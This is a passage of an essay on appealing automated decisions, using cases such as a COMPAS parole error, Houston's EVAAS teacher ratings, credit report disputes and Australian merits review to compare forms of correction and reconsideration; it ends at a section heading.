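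Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years for his part in an armed robbery, committed when he was sixteen, in which a car dealership employee died. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high score for prison misconduct on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment whose maker keeps the weights secret. Prison staff answer part of the form themselves, and the official who assessed Rodríguez had ticked yes to question 19, on whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

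Rodríguez knew prisoners with similar backgrounds who let him see their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Staff then reassessed another prisoner and changed the answer to that question from yes to no, and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This gave Rodríguez good reason to think the error was material, though it does not prove that his own score would have fallen as far.

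He wrote to a supervisor. In September the rehabilitation coordinator replied that the answer should change and that the board should not use the original assessment at his next hearing. Nobody carried out a new one, even after he filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went back before the board with the same score. In Wexler's shorter account, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), he could not persuade anyone to correct the error. The longer account is more troubling because he did persuade the coordinator and it made no difference. Re-running a questionnaire with one changed answer is about as easy as a re-run can be, but he had no procedure that could make anyone do it.

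The commissioners granted him parole anyway, after one of them remarked on how young he had been at the time of the crime. He left prison in May, ten months after the first refusal. People who make the final decision can sometimes disregard a wrong score, but the first panel, which had the same power, relied on the score.

Question 19 may not have a factual answer. The words "appear" and "notable" ask for an opinion, and COMPAS takes the official disciplinary record as a separate input. An appeal system limited strictly to facts might therefore have rejected Rodríguez's appeal. The reasoning in *Nowak* about examiners' comments suggests that the answer could still be corrected as a factual error, because once prison staff had agreed that it should be "no", a form marked "yes" no longer recorded their opinion.

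### Reproducing the original decision

A re-run is straightforward if the landlord still uses the same formula. If the formula has changed since the refusal, the landlord has to choose between the old version and the current one, and the choice can decide the case. Suppose removing both violations from the applicant's file gives her a score of 70, but the landlord has raised the threshold from 60 to 75 since refusing her. She would pass under the old rules but fail under the new ones.

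The rerun should normally use the old version, because she is asking whether she would have got the flat if her file had been right. Using the new threshold would put her at a disadvantage because somebody else's mistake took time to correct. For the same reason, the rerun should use the true facts as they stood on the day of the original decision.

There are exceptions. If the landlord dropped the old version because it was faulty, it makes little sense to use it again. A benefits agency may need both versions, the old one to work out what it owes for past months and the current one to set future payments.

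To re-run an old decision, an organisation must have kept the following:

- the inputs exactly as the system received them, and where each one came from
- the version of the model, with the code that prepares its inputs
- the threshold and any other rules in force that day
- the output, and anything a member of staff did to it afterwards

The code that prepares the inputs, where RentGrow's alleged error arose, is easy to forget. An organisation that keeps only the final score can tell the applicant what happened but cannot find out what would have happened with the right data. Keeping all of this reduces privacy, since the organisation holds on to details about people it turned down. A reasonable compromise is to keep those details until the appeal deadline passes.

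Some systems can give different answers to the same question. Language models, for example, often choose each next word partly at random from the likely options. Suppose a landlord asks one to read each application and reply "accept" or "refuse". With the stranger's violation in the file, the model accepts the applicant in 30 runs out of 100. Without it, the model accepts her in 60. The error halves her chance of acceptance, but a single re-run on the corrected file still has a 40% chance of refusing her, and she might then conclude that the error made no difference. Another applicant with a 30% chance of acceptance and no error on file could get a second run just by disputing something.

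Saving the random settings makes a run easier to repeat, but it does not always remove the variation, and it reproduces only one random outcome. It is better to run the original and corrected files many times each and compare the results. Here the landlord would see acceptances rise from 30% to 60%, and could adopt a rule of following the majority. The landlord may also find that the model usually accepts the *uncorrected* file. In that case the refusal was due to chance, and there may be no wrong input to correct. If the landlord rents the model, the supplier may have withdrawn the old version, and then nobody can repeat the original decision exactly.

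### When a correction affects other people

In the rental example, one applicant's correction takes nothing from the others as long as there are enough flats, but in a competition it can. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by score and interviews the top ten. If a correction lifts one applicant from 14th place to 8th, the six people who were 8th to 13th each drop a place, but only the applicant who was 10th, and is now 11th, loses an interview.

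If the employer has not sent the invitations, it can use the new ranking. If the invitations have gone out, the obvious answer is to interview eleven people. That adds one interview, while withdrawing the tenth invitation would punish somebody who did nothing wrong. Once the employer has hired someone, it may only be able to offer the applicant who appealed a place in the next round or some money. The same is true once a landlord has let a single flat. Employers could avoid some of these problems by showing applicants the data used to rank them and allowing a few days for corrections before finalizing the ranking.

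A right to correct one's own file also does not help someone who is ranked lower because of an error in another person's file. The person in 11th place may have missed an interview because the file of the person in 6th wrongly lists a qualification. The person in 11th cannot see that file, and the person in 6th has little reason to report the error.

Houston's public schools faced this difficulty on a much larger scale. Between 2011 and 2015, the school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. The district sorted the results into five ratings, the lowest for scores below −2, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

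The district had a printed answer for teachers who asked why nobody could recalculate their scores. Changing one teacher's information would mean analysing the whole district again, at the district's expense, and this "has the potential to change all other teachers' reports". So the district would not promptly correct a mistake even when somebody found one.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that their due process claim was strong enough to go to trial. SAS kept its code secret, the district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with far more access than any teacher had. Each score depended on all the others, giving the system what the judge called a "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher facing dismissal would therefore have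 needed the data behind everyone's scores to check her own.

Most of the resulting changes to other teachers' scores would probably have been tiny, since one teacher's students are a small part of a statewide average. The change could have been large for a colleague if the original mistake had credited some students to the wrong teacher. Even a tiny change can matter near a cut-off, because −1.99 and −2.01 earned different ratings. But the district might not have needed a full re-analysis to correct the error. It could have asked SAS to re-estimate the one teacher's score with the comparison figures held fixed, and then looked separately at any colleague whose students were involved. The result might have differed slightly from that of a full re-analysis, but it would have been more accurate than a score the district knew to be wrong.

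The judge also separated errors in the scores from objections to the method. The opinion uses "accuracy" to mean only that SAS used the right data and calculated the score correctly by its own formula. The teachers had also argued that EVAAS was too unreliable and biased to be used to judge teaching, but they lost on that point because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". They could go to trial over whether they could check their scores for mistakes, but not over whether the scoring method was sensible. The district settled, and according to the AFT, the national teachers' union, it agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

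### How credit disputes work

Credit reporting is the longest-running example of a remedy that only corrects facts. In 1970, Congress gave Americans the right to dispute errors in their credit reports. Three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on roughly 200 million people. They build these files from data that about 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other "furnishers" send them.

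When a consumer disputes an item, the bureau must investigate free of charge. Under the U.S. Code, it has 30 days, plus up to 15 more if the consumer sends further relevant information during that time. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must forward it to the furnisher with all the relevant information from the consumer. The bureau must delete or change anything it finds inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, and send the consumer the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing the investigation. It may restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate. On paper, this puts the burden of proof on the record keepers, but a bureau can drop a dispute as frivolous if the consumer has not provided enough information to investigate it.

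The bureaus send disputes to furnishers through an electronic system called eOscar, which reduces each complaint to a short code, such as one for "not mine", with limited room for explanation. For years, the bureaus often did not forward the letters and receipts that consumers sent them. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes a new version of eOscar, introduced after the agency's 2012 study, that lets lenders see those documents and requires them to review them before they finish investigating. By the end of 2013, consumers could also upload documents online.

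A worker who sees a document may not have time to weigh it. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes over 38 million items in 2021, or about 222,000 items each. If each worked eight hours a day for 250 days, they had a little over half a minute per item. Software settles many disputes without a worker, so the real average may be longer, and TransUnion says it has since added staff. But the workload helps explain why so many investigations amount to asking the furnisher whether its own record is right.

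### How many corrections matter

The best evidence on how often credit reports are wrong still comes from the FTC's 2012 study, which followed people through the whole dispute process. The researchers invited a random sample from the bureaus' files and sent proportionally more invitations to people with low scores, who reply less often. The 1,001 participants reviewed 2,968 reports over the phone with a trained helper. If someone found a possible error in information that affects credit scores, the helper drafted a dispute letter for them to sign and post. The letters did not mention the study, so the bureaus had no obvious reason to treat them differently from other disputes.

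The researchers fetched the disputed reports again at least eight weeks later. FICO, the company behind the credit score most lenders use, had saved the original reports and calculated what each score would be with the disputed items changed. This is close to an ideal re-run because it separates the effect of the correction from any other changes in the person's finances.

| Result | People | Share of the 1,001 |
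|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 21% |
| At least one credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 5% |

Three-quarters of the people who won a correction did not move to a better tier, so most corrections would probably not have changed the terms of a car loan. But 5% of 200 million people is ten million, and a single point can be enough for someone just below a boundary. The FTC did not ask any lender to reconsider an application, so even the last row counts improved scores, not reversed decisions. Corrections can also lower a score, as happened to 9 of the 129 people whose scores changed. This suggests that an organisation offering a re-run should say in advance whether it might leave the person worse off.

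These figures may overstate or understate the number of errors. Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, and those who did had more help than an ordinary consumer gets. A bureau may delete a true item because the furnisher cannot confirm it, so some "errors" may not have been errors, and it may also keep items that are false. Of the 262 people who filed disputes, 56 got no change and 109 got only some of the changes they wanted. The study could not measure errors that helped people, since participants mostly disputed negative items.

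About a year later, the FTC followed up with some of these people. Of the 121 it interviewed who had unresolved disputes, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still thought at least one item was wrong, and half of those had decided to give up. Forty per cent of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the item would stay. They may have forgotten, but someone who does not know the result of a dispute cannot do much about it. Of 202 people who had won a change, only two had seen a deleted item reappear.

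### The surge in complaints since 2023

Consumers who cannot resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and requires a reply. The law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports about 70,000 credit reporting complaints in January 2023 and more than 460,000 in October 2025. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) gives a total of about 5.8 million for 2025, or 88% of all complaints the CFPB received that year.

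Complaints can increase several times over in three years without a matching fall in the accuracy of credit reports. A person can file separate complaints against up to four companies in one visit to the CFPB's website. The CFPB also blames credit repair firms that dispute accurate debts for a fee, social media personalities who urge their followers to complain, and AI tools that can file complaints for people. A remedy that makes entries easy to challenge but hard to check will attract complaints like these, especially if unverified entries must be removed.

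Real errors may get lost among the other complaints. ProPublica analysed the CFPB's data and found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Over the same period, the CFPB's new leadership froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion. Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* counts six dismissed credit reporting cases in all. Equifax's rate did not fall in the same way. In January 2025, just before the administration changed, it had agreed to pay $15 million and reform its handling of disputes.

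That contrast is fairly good evidence that enforcement makes a difference, but the figures are messy. By the CFPB's count, the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, such as a change to a report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both can be true because complaints rose so quickly and Equifax mostly kept up. The CFPB also found that companies had defined this relief differently. TransUnion says it now sends some third-party complaints to a different internal channel, and Experian says it investigates every legitimate complaint.

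In 2026 the CFPB made its complaint system harder to use. *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (PYMNTS, 2026) dates the announcement to 24 June. People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and the agency shows them a notice to dispute the item with the credit bureau before they complain. The agency is also considering whether to let bureaus send back complaints from people who have not disputed the item first.

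It is reasonable to ask people to try the bureau first, but bureaus and consumers often disagree about whether they did. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), around 90% of the consumers who complained about errors or failed investigations said they had already tried to fix the problem. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was at least as high as the consumers'. Unless Experian's customers are very different from everyone else, at least one of these companies keeps poor records of past disputes. If bureaus could return complaints because the person hadn't tried them first, a mistake about whether the person had done so could prevent the original error from being corrected.

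According to ProPublica, Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, saw her credit score fall by about 85 points because her reports listed her former husband's $240,000 student loan. She disputed the debt twice with the credit bureaus and then went to the CFPB, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified it as hers. In December 2025 she wrote again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request had come from her. Sheppard had been hoping to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. She sued all three companies in January 2026.

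## Full reconsideration and the forms of review short of it

In full reconsideration, which lawyers call de novo review, somebody with authority to change the decision decides the case afresh, on all the evidence, without presuming that the first answer was right. A rental applicant needs this if her file is accurate but she thinks 15 points is too much to take off for an old violation. A perfect process for disputing factual errors would have fixed Rebecca Sheppard's credit reports, which listed a loan that was not hers, but it would not help this applicant.

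The reviewer may still consider the score, because a low score from a well-tested system is evidence about a tenant, much as a bad reference is. A reviewer who defers to the score goes further and treats it as decisive unless the applicant proves it wrong.

### What a reviewer may reopen

Several kinds of review do more than correct a file but less than decide the case again from the start. Another kind examines the method used to make the decisions rather than the individual case.

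| Review | What the appellant must show | What the reviewer examines | What follows if she succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | An entry is false | The entry and the evidence for it | A corrected file, but the refusal stands |
| Record and re-run | An input is false | The input, then the new result | A new decision if the score crosses the threshold |
| Malfunction | The output does not fit the inputs and the intended method | The calculation, the software's logs, and how staff used the output | A repair and a re-run, often for other people too |
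| New evidence | A relevant fact for which the system has no input | That fact and its bearing on the refusal | An adjusted decision, with the method unchanged |
| Full reconsideration | Only that the decision went against her | The whole case | The reviewer's decision replaces the first one |
| Model or rule | The method is unlawful, unreliable or unreasonable | Results across many people, the weights and the threshold | A changed method, and perhaps new decisions for past applicants |

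Malfunction review covers cases where every input is true but the system still did something nobody intended. Suppose a bug subtracts the 10 points for low income twice, so that the applicant scores 30 instead of 40. Anyone with her file and the formula could find the fault. Faults in a statistical model are harder to find because nobody wrote down what score she should get. Engineers can check that the right version ran, that it received her yearly rather than monthly income, and that the landlord used it on the kind of applicant it was built for. If it passes all these checks, a bad prediction is not a malfunction. In Huang and Grote's example, the vegan patient received a bad prediction from a model that worked as designed.

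That patient has new evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for considering it. Suppose a system has identical data on 100 rental applicants, 40 of whom would pay the rent. It refuses them all and is wrong about 40. But 20 of the 100 can show that an investigation cleared them of a violation, and 15 of those 20 would pay. A landlord who accepts only those 20 is wrong about 5 of them and about 25 of the other 80, for a total of 30 mistakes instead of 40. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes. The proof assumes the best possible prediction both with and without the extra evidence, and counting mistakes is the right measure only if wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly refusing them.

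The first assumption is a large one, because a leasing agent who hears about a cleared violation has no table showing that 15 in 20 such applicants pay. The landlord has no model that includes the new fact, so, as Freiesleben and colleagues accept, the applicant has to explain why that fact changes her chances, and the two sides often end up negotiating. The argument gives a landlord good reason to hear the evidence but does not guarantee that the landlord will weigh it well.

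Reviewing the model requires evidence that a single applicant seldom has. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government agency's claim over software that filtered out job applicants aged over 55. Stewart points out that the agency could show the pattern only because it could examine results across applicants. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions to an Australian consultation, found that some respondents wanted people to be able to contest a system's training data and decision rules. Several also warned that individuals would struggle to do so with complex and opaque systems.

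Cost is also a problem. American courts decide how much procedure a government owes someone by weighing the expense against what the person could lose and how likely more procedure is to prevent a mistake. *Technological Due Process*, a law review article, argues that this test copes badly with automated systems. Working out how a system reaches its answers is a large one-time expense, while the benefit builds up over many decisions. A formula that has refused ten thousand people a flat might justify that expense, but a single refusal hardly ever would.

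### Merits review in Australia

A reviewer who reconsiders a case fully still has to know what question to answer. If the landlord tells her to take off 15 points per violation and refuse anyone below 60, she will get 40 again, and her fresh decision will only repeat the algorithm's calculation by hand. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, ask whether a review by an algorithm would produce the same result. The same worry applies to a human who has to follow the algorithm's rules.

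Lyons and colleagues explain that someone who objects to an Australian federal government decision may have two ways to challenge it. In merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, law and policy and can make a fresh decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the official decided lawfully. If not, the court can order the official to decide again but cannot make the decision itself. People usually start with merits review inside the agency and may then be able to take the case to an independent tribunal.

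The leading case is *Drake v Minister for Immigration & Ethnic Affairs* (1979). Drake was an American who had lived in Australia for ten years. A court convicted him of possessing cannabis and sentenced him to twelve months in prison, with release after three. The law let the minister deport non-citizens sentenced to a year or more, and the minister ordered Drake's deportation. There was no factual error to correct, because Drake was a non-citizen and his sentence met the one-year threshold.

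Drake appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which Parliament had set up four years earlier, and then to the Federal Court. The court held that the tribunal had to ask whether deportation was the "correct or preferable" decision on the material before it. "Correct" covers cases in which the law allows only one answer, and "preferable" covers those, like Drake's, in which it allows several. The tribunal could not uphold the decision just because the minister had followed his own policy. It could also consider material the minister had not seen, so an appellant could bring new evidence.

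The case went back to the tribunal, where Justice Brennan dealt with the policy. The tribunal was as free as the minister to apply it or not. He thought it should ordinarily apply a lawful policy, since people in the same position ought to get the same treatment, but not where doing so would produce an unjust result in the particular case. In an earlier deportation appeal he had split the task into four questions, which adapt well to the landlord:

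1. Did the decision maker have the power to decide this way at all? A landlord may refuse an applicant, but not on grounds that housing law forbids.
2. Is the policy consistent with the law? The scoring formula plays the part of the policy.
3. Is there a reason not to apply the policy, either generally or in this case? The applicant can argue here that 15 points is too harsh for everybody, or too harsh for someone whose violations date from a long stay in hospital.
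4. Taking everything into account, what is the right or preferable decision?

On this model, the reviewer starts from the formula and may depart from it for a reason she can state. This seems better than requiring her to follow the formula, which would prevent her from reconsidering the judgement, or letting her ignore it, which would make the outcome depend on her opinion that day.

A tribunal reviewing a minister's decision can consult the purposes of the statute that gives the minister the power to decide. A private landlord may choose tenants for almost any lawful reason, so a reviewer needs an agreed aim, such as finding tenants who will pay the rent and look after the flat, to tell whether a new decision is "preferable" to the system's or just different.

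A reviewing body can also have more power to reconsider a decision than to change it. At the time of *Drake*, the tribunal could replace many kinds of government decision with its own, but in deportation cases it could only recommend that the minister reconsider. A new body, the Administrative Review Tribunal, took over its work in 2024.

### How far a reviewer should defer

Two reviewers who look at the same file can differ in how far they defer to the first decision. American appeal courts use three main standards of review. They decide questions of law de novo, giving the trial judge's answer no special weight. They overturn a judge's finding of fact only for clear error, which means they are firmly convinced the judge made a mistake. They overturn a choice that the law leaves to the judge, such as whether to postpone a hearing, only for abuse of discretion, which roughly means that no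 reasonable judge would have made that choice.

The standard of review can decide an appeal. Suppose the landlord has removed the stranger's violation from the applicant's file, which brings her score to 55. The remaining violation took 15 points off her score, but the reviewer would have taken off 10. If the reviewer decides the case de novo, she raises the score to 60 and the applicant gets the flat. If she reviews for abuse of discretion, she has to ask whether a sensible landlord could choose 15. Presumably one could, so the refusal stands even though the reviewer disagrees with it.

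A 2018 case in the High Court of Australia shows how little a deferential court may examine. A migration tribunal had gone ahead without two people who had not responded to it, and the complaint was that it should have adjourned and tried to contact them again. The judges asked whether going ahead was legally unreasonable, and did not have to decide whether they would have adjourned themselves. One judgment called going ahead "perfectly explicable" given the history.

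Appeal courts defer to the first decision maker for several reasons. The trial judge watched the witnesses and could see who hesitated. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court said that deference was right even when all the evidence was on paper, because trial judges have experience in finding facts and a second court's review of them would take a lot of time and add little accuracy. Sometimes the law gives the choice to the first decision maker.

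Little of this applies to the rental score without more evidence. The system heard no witnesses, the reviewer can read everything it used, and its work is easy to repeat. A model trained on many thousands of tenancies may contain something like experience, and it treats identical files alike, but its maker has to show that the scores predict what they are supposed to. The CFPB found no independent public evidence that tenant scores do. Where good evidence exists, a reviewer should take it seriously. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a Psyche essay on appeals to humans, warns that adding human review even to a simple tool tends to produce more mistakes.

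That argument supports deferring to the model on factors it takes into account. If the applicant says her income predicts payment better than her violations do, a well-tested model that weighs both may well be right. But if she says an investigation cleared her, the reviewer can't defer to the score on that point, because the model didn't consider it.

Equally good models can also disagree. Suppose a company trains 100 models on the same data, all equally accurate overall, and 70 would refuse this applicant while 30 would accept her. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general result and argue that organisations should tell people how far such models disagree in their case, although they accept that training the extra models could be a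 burden. The disagreement undermines the argument that the landlord should trust this model because of its track record, since the 30 that would have accepted her have the same record, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong.

A generous standard of review may have little effect if reviewers defer to the computer. *Technological Due Process* describes a tendency among hearing officers to presume that computer systems are infallible. An officer who is supposed to decide afresh but thinks this way will in practice overturn only obvious mistakes. Asking reviewers to reach a provisional view before they see the score might help, though it would temporarily hide some useful evidence from them.

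### Four ways to write a right to contest

A legislature has to turn these choices into a right that people can use. Kaminski and Urban sort such rights along two axes. One runs from rules, which fix the steps and deadlines in advance, to standards, which set a general aim and leave the details to whoever applies them. The other runs from rights that mostly guarantee a procedure to rights that also say what the person is entitled to. Together, the axes give four types of right, and Kaminski and Urban examine four existing laws to show how these types work.

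The American system for online copyright complaints consists mainly of procedural rules. When a copyright owner sends a notice, the platform takes the material down. If the user objects, the platform restores it within a set time unless the owner sues. The Fair Credit Billing Act also sets fixed deadlines, but it defines the billing errors that a credit card holder can dispute, including charges for goods the seller never delivered. The European "right to be forgotten" gives people a substantive claim to have certain search results about them removed, but the search engine has to weigh privacy against the public's interest in the information. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is a procedural standard with little detail, which Kaminski and Urban call "barely articulated".

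Rules work well for correction, because a law can list the entries people may dispute, set a deadline and require a re-run. Full reconsideration needs a standard, because nobody can list in advance every good reason for treating an applicant differently. But a right that guarantees only a second look doesn't define when an appeal should succeed. For appeals without clear criteria, Stewart proposes published standards and a system of precedents. Australia's "correct or preferable" standard is vague, but forty-odd years of published decisions have given appellants some idea of what it means.

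### The three rental complaints

A correction and a re-run deal with the stranger's violation but leave the applicant at 55. Her appeal now depends on her complaint about the other violation, which an investigation later cleared her of.

If the landlord's system counts reports and not actual breaches, that entry is accurate, and the system has no field for how an investigation ended. A re-run will produce 55 every time. Malfunction review will not help either, because the landlord designed the system to take off 15 points for a reported violation.

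Review of new evidence can help the applicant. The reviewer accepts the rest of the score and considers only how the investigation should affect the 15-point deduction for the reported violation. She may think that a report rejected by an investigation should count for nothing, in which case the applicant gets the flat. Or she may suspect that the investigation merely failed to prove the violation and that some risk remains. She does not need to choose an exact deduction. The applicant needs 60 points and would have 70 without any deduction for the violation, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the rejected report justifies deducting more than 10. Most people would probably say it does not.

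This result depends on letting the reviewer change how much a true entry counts, which a rule limiting appeals to false entries would not allow.

When an applicant complains that 15 points is too harsh, the right form of review depends on her reason. If the reason is that she was in hospital, the reviewer can treat the stay as new evidence, but may have to look at the whole case, which amounts to full reconsideration. This is because whether violations from that time predict anything depends on how the applicant has lived since, what her references say and whether she can now afford the rent.

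If the applicant objects that old violations are weak evidence about anyone, her complaint logically belongs in a review of the model. But that review could take years, and changing the deduction for future applicants would not by itself get her a flat. Full reconsideration of her case could, but the reviewer might agree with her and accept her application without changing the formula, so the next applicant with two old violations would still be refused. A reviewer who finds a general fault should therefore have a duty to report it to whoever controls the model.

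### Choosing the review, and who gets to choose

A sensible rule is to send each complaint to the narrowest review that could change the outcome if the applicant's claim is true. The claim has to be taken as true at this stage because someone must choose the review before anyone has tested the evidence. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. A serious possibility of error should be enough to start a review. The applicant who says that an investigation cleared her might produce a letter as evidence, and the reviewer can decide later how much weight to give it.

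If a narrow review leaves the refusal in place, the rest of the complaint should move on to the next review without a new form or deadline. The rental applicant would get her re-run and a score of 55, and her letter would go to somebody who could consider it. The landlord could accept her application at that point, without having to decide whether 15 points is fair.

Access to the system would help people find the right review. Huang and Grote, Freiesleben and colleagues, and Stewart all propose letting people submit altered inputs and see the results. The rental applicant could learn this way that removing the stranger's violation would not be enough. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, partly because someone with enough of them can reconstruct the model. They would also provide case workers, since an applicant may not know which facts about her life are worth testing. This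 landlord's formula is so simple that three or four well-chosen queries would reveal all of it. That seems to matter little here, but it would matter to a company that sells a score.

*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) treats finding the right avenue as a separate step in seeking redress, with its own difficulties. The applicant usually cannot see which step of the decision went wrong, so she should be able to describe what happened in her own words and leave the organisation, which knows how the system works, to classify the appeal.

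But the organisation also has an interest in the answer. A landlord can file the letter about the cleared violation under "data dispute", truthfully confirm that somebody reported a violation on that date, and close the case. RentGrow's alleged practice of labelling disputes about later changes to a record "invalid" had much the same effect.

Organisations can also prevent a complaint about an automated decision method from leading to a review of that method. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 public disputes over AI systems. In Arkansas, where an algorithm set disabled people's hours of home care, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm. The insurer UnitedHealth, facing a lawsuit over a tool used in coverage decisions, stressed that the tool only advised its staff. If that description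 is accurate, it matters a good deal in deciding who should answer for a refusal, but it can also turn a complaint about the model into one about the employee who followed it.

People can sometimes overcome this obstacle by changing their complaint. Idaho set care budgets with a formula that it claimed was a trade secret. Pi and colleagues describe how the plaintiffs stopped attacking the formula directly and argued instead that the state had given them no fair chance to contest their cuts. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the system, but fourteen years into the dispute the state had still not fully complied. These cases all reached courts, regulators or the press, so they are a poor guide to how often organisations misclassify ordinary complaints, but they do show that these methods exist and can work for years.

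An organisation should have to tell the applicant in writing which review it chose and how it understood her complaint. She should then be able to challenge that choice before someone who did not make it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that private organisations have an appeal unit separate from the people who made the decision, with further appeals going to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. When it is unclear which review is right, as with the cleared violation, the organisation should default to the wider one, because a reviewer with wide powers can correct a bad judgement as well as the simple errors that a clerk could find by comparing records.

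Applicants can exaggerate too, and some would blame every decision that went against them on a fault in the whole system. Requiring a serious possibility of error should stop most of those complaints early. A regulator could catch abuse by companies by asking each one how it had sorted its appeals. A company that classed nearly all of them as data disputes, and then confirmed nearly all of the data, would need to explain why.

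## What a human reviewer adds

Sending an appeal to the right reviewer helps only if the reviewer can do something the system could not. People who call for "a human in the loop" often don't specify what that is. An organisation may want the reviewer to check a document, use their own judgement or simply hear the applicant out, and a person who does one of these well may be bad at another.

### The reviewer's tasks

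A reviewer in the rental case might do any of five things. She could verify a disputed fact, such as whose violation is on the file. She could notice an implausible input that nobody has disputed, such as a violation dated to when the applicant was eleven. She could supply a fact the system has no input for, such as the stay in hospital. She could judge how much an old violation should count. She could also answer to the applicant by listening, giving reasons and taking responsibility for the result.

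| Task | Authority | Training | Time | Evidence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a fact | To correct the record and order a re-run | Reading leases, court files and identity papers | Minutes, plus any wait for a reply | A record that does not derive from the disputed entry | From whoever supplied the entry |
| Notice an implausible input | To pause the decision and query the source | Knowing what ordinary files look like | Enough to read the inputs and not just the score | The inputs and the original records | From targets that reward agreement |
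| Supply a missing fact | To depart from the output | Knowing what the system already counts | A conversation with the applicant | Her account and something to support it | From whoever designed the formula |
| Exercise judgement | To replace the decision | Experience of similar cases and how they turned out | Enough to read the whole case | Everything relevant, including how well the score predicts | From the first decision maker |
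| Answer to the applicant | To put a mistake right | Listening and explaining | A hearing or a proper letter | The real reasons for the refusal | Enough to admit that the organisation was wrong |

Software can do some of the verifying, since checks such as comparing two dates of birth require no insight. Answering to the applicant is the hardest task to automate, though it doesn't necessarily make the decision more accurate. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness and links human oversight to them. A study that counts wrong predictions cannot measure accountability or empathy, so a reviewer who is never more accurate than the formula may still be worth having. But a sympathetic hearing is worth much less if the reviewer has no power to change the decision.

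### The broken leg

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared formulas with expert judgement and mostly favoured the formulas, but he described a case in which an observer should obviously ignore one. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, as he does nearly every week. The observer knows that the man has just broken his leg.

The formula itself may be sound. Broken legs are so rare that its data may not have included any, in which case no statistical method could have learned their effect. The observer doesn't need statistics to know how a broken leg affects a person's plans. For the same reason, a reviewer can sometimes correct a model trained on many thousands of tenancies, even if she has studied far fewer.

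The example works because a doctor can confirm the fact, its effect is close to certain, and the formula has not already counted it. Suppose the rental applicant's parents have paid a full year's rent into the landlord's account. A bank statement can prove this, and the year's rent is covered whatever her income. By contrast, nobody has measured how well a reviewer's impression that the applicant "came across as responsible" predicts whether she will pay. The hospital stay falls between these two cases, because the applicant can easily prove the dates but the reviewer must judge how far the stay excuses the violations.

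The case for an override can be put more exactly. Let e be the chance that the refusal was a mistake, given everything the reviewer now knows. Let R be the cost of wrongly refusing someone and A the cost of wrongly accepting someone. Overriding the refusal does more good than harm on average if

e × R > (1 − e) × A, or equivalently e > A / (A + R).

If wrongly upholding a refusal is as bad as wrongly overturning one, the reviewer should override only when the refusal is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly upholding it is twice as bad, a chance above one in three that the refusal is wrong is enough. A decisive fact can raise that chance close to 100%, whereas a vague doubt hardly changes it.

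Suppose 30 of every 100 refusals are mistakes, and wrongly approving an applicant is as bad as wrongly refusing one. A reviewer who reverses 20 of the 100 at random will correct about 6 mistakes and make about 14 new ones. Another reviewer reverses only the 10 refusals in which the applicant proves a decisive fact, and is right about 9 of them, so she corrects 9 mistakes and adds 1. But nearly every applicant has something unusual about them, and a reviewer with complete freedom can persuade herself that it is decisive every time.

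Formulas have a good record at combining information. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared experts with statistical methods in predicting human health and behaviour. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others the two did about equally well, and the experts did clearly better in only a few.

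These results favour tested formulas, and the CFPB could not find such tests for tenant scores. They also cover only how to combine information, and people are often good at finding it. This may explain an apparent disagreement with a case study of lending by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, which found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A person can make enquiries when documents conflict or information is missing, but a hunch is unlikely to improve on the score when a case is ambiguous only because the score is close to the threshold.

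### Screeners with the wrong scores

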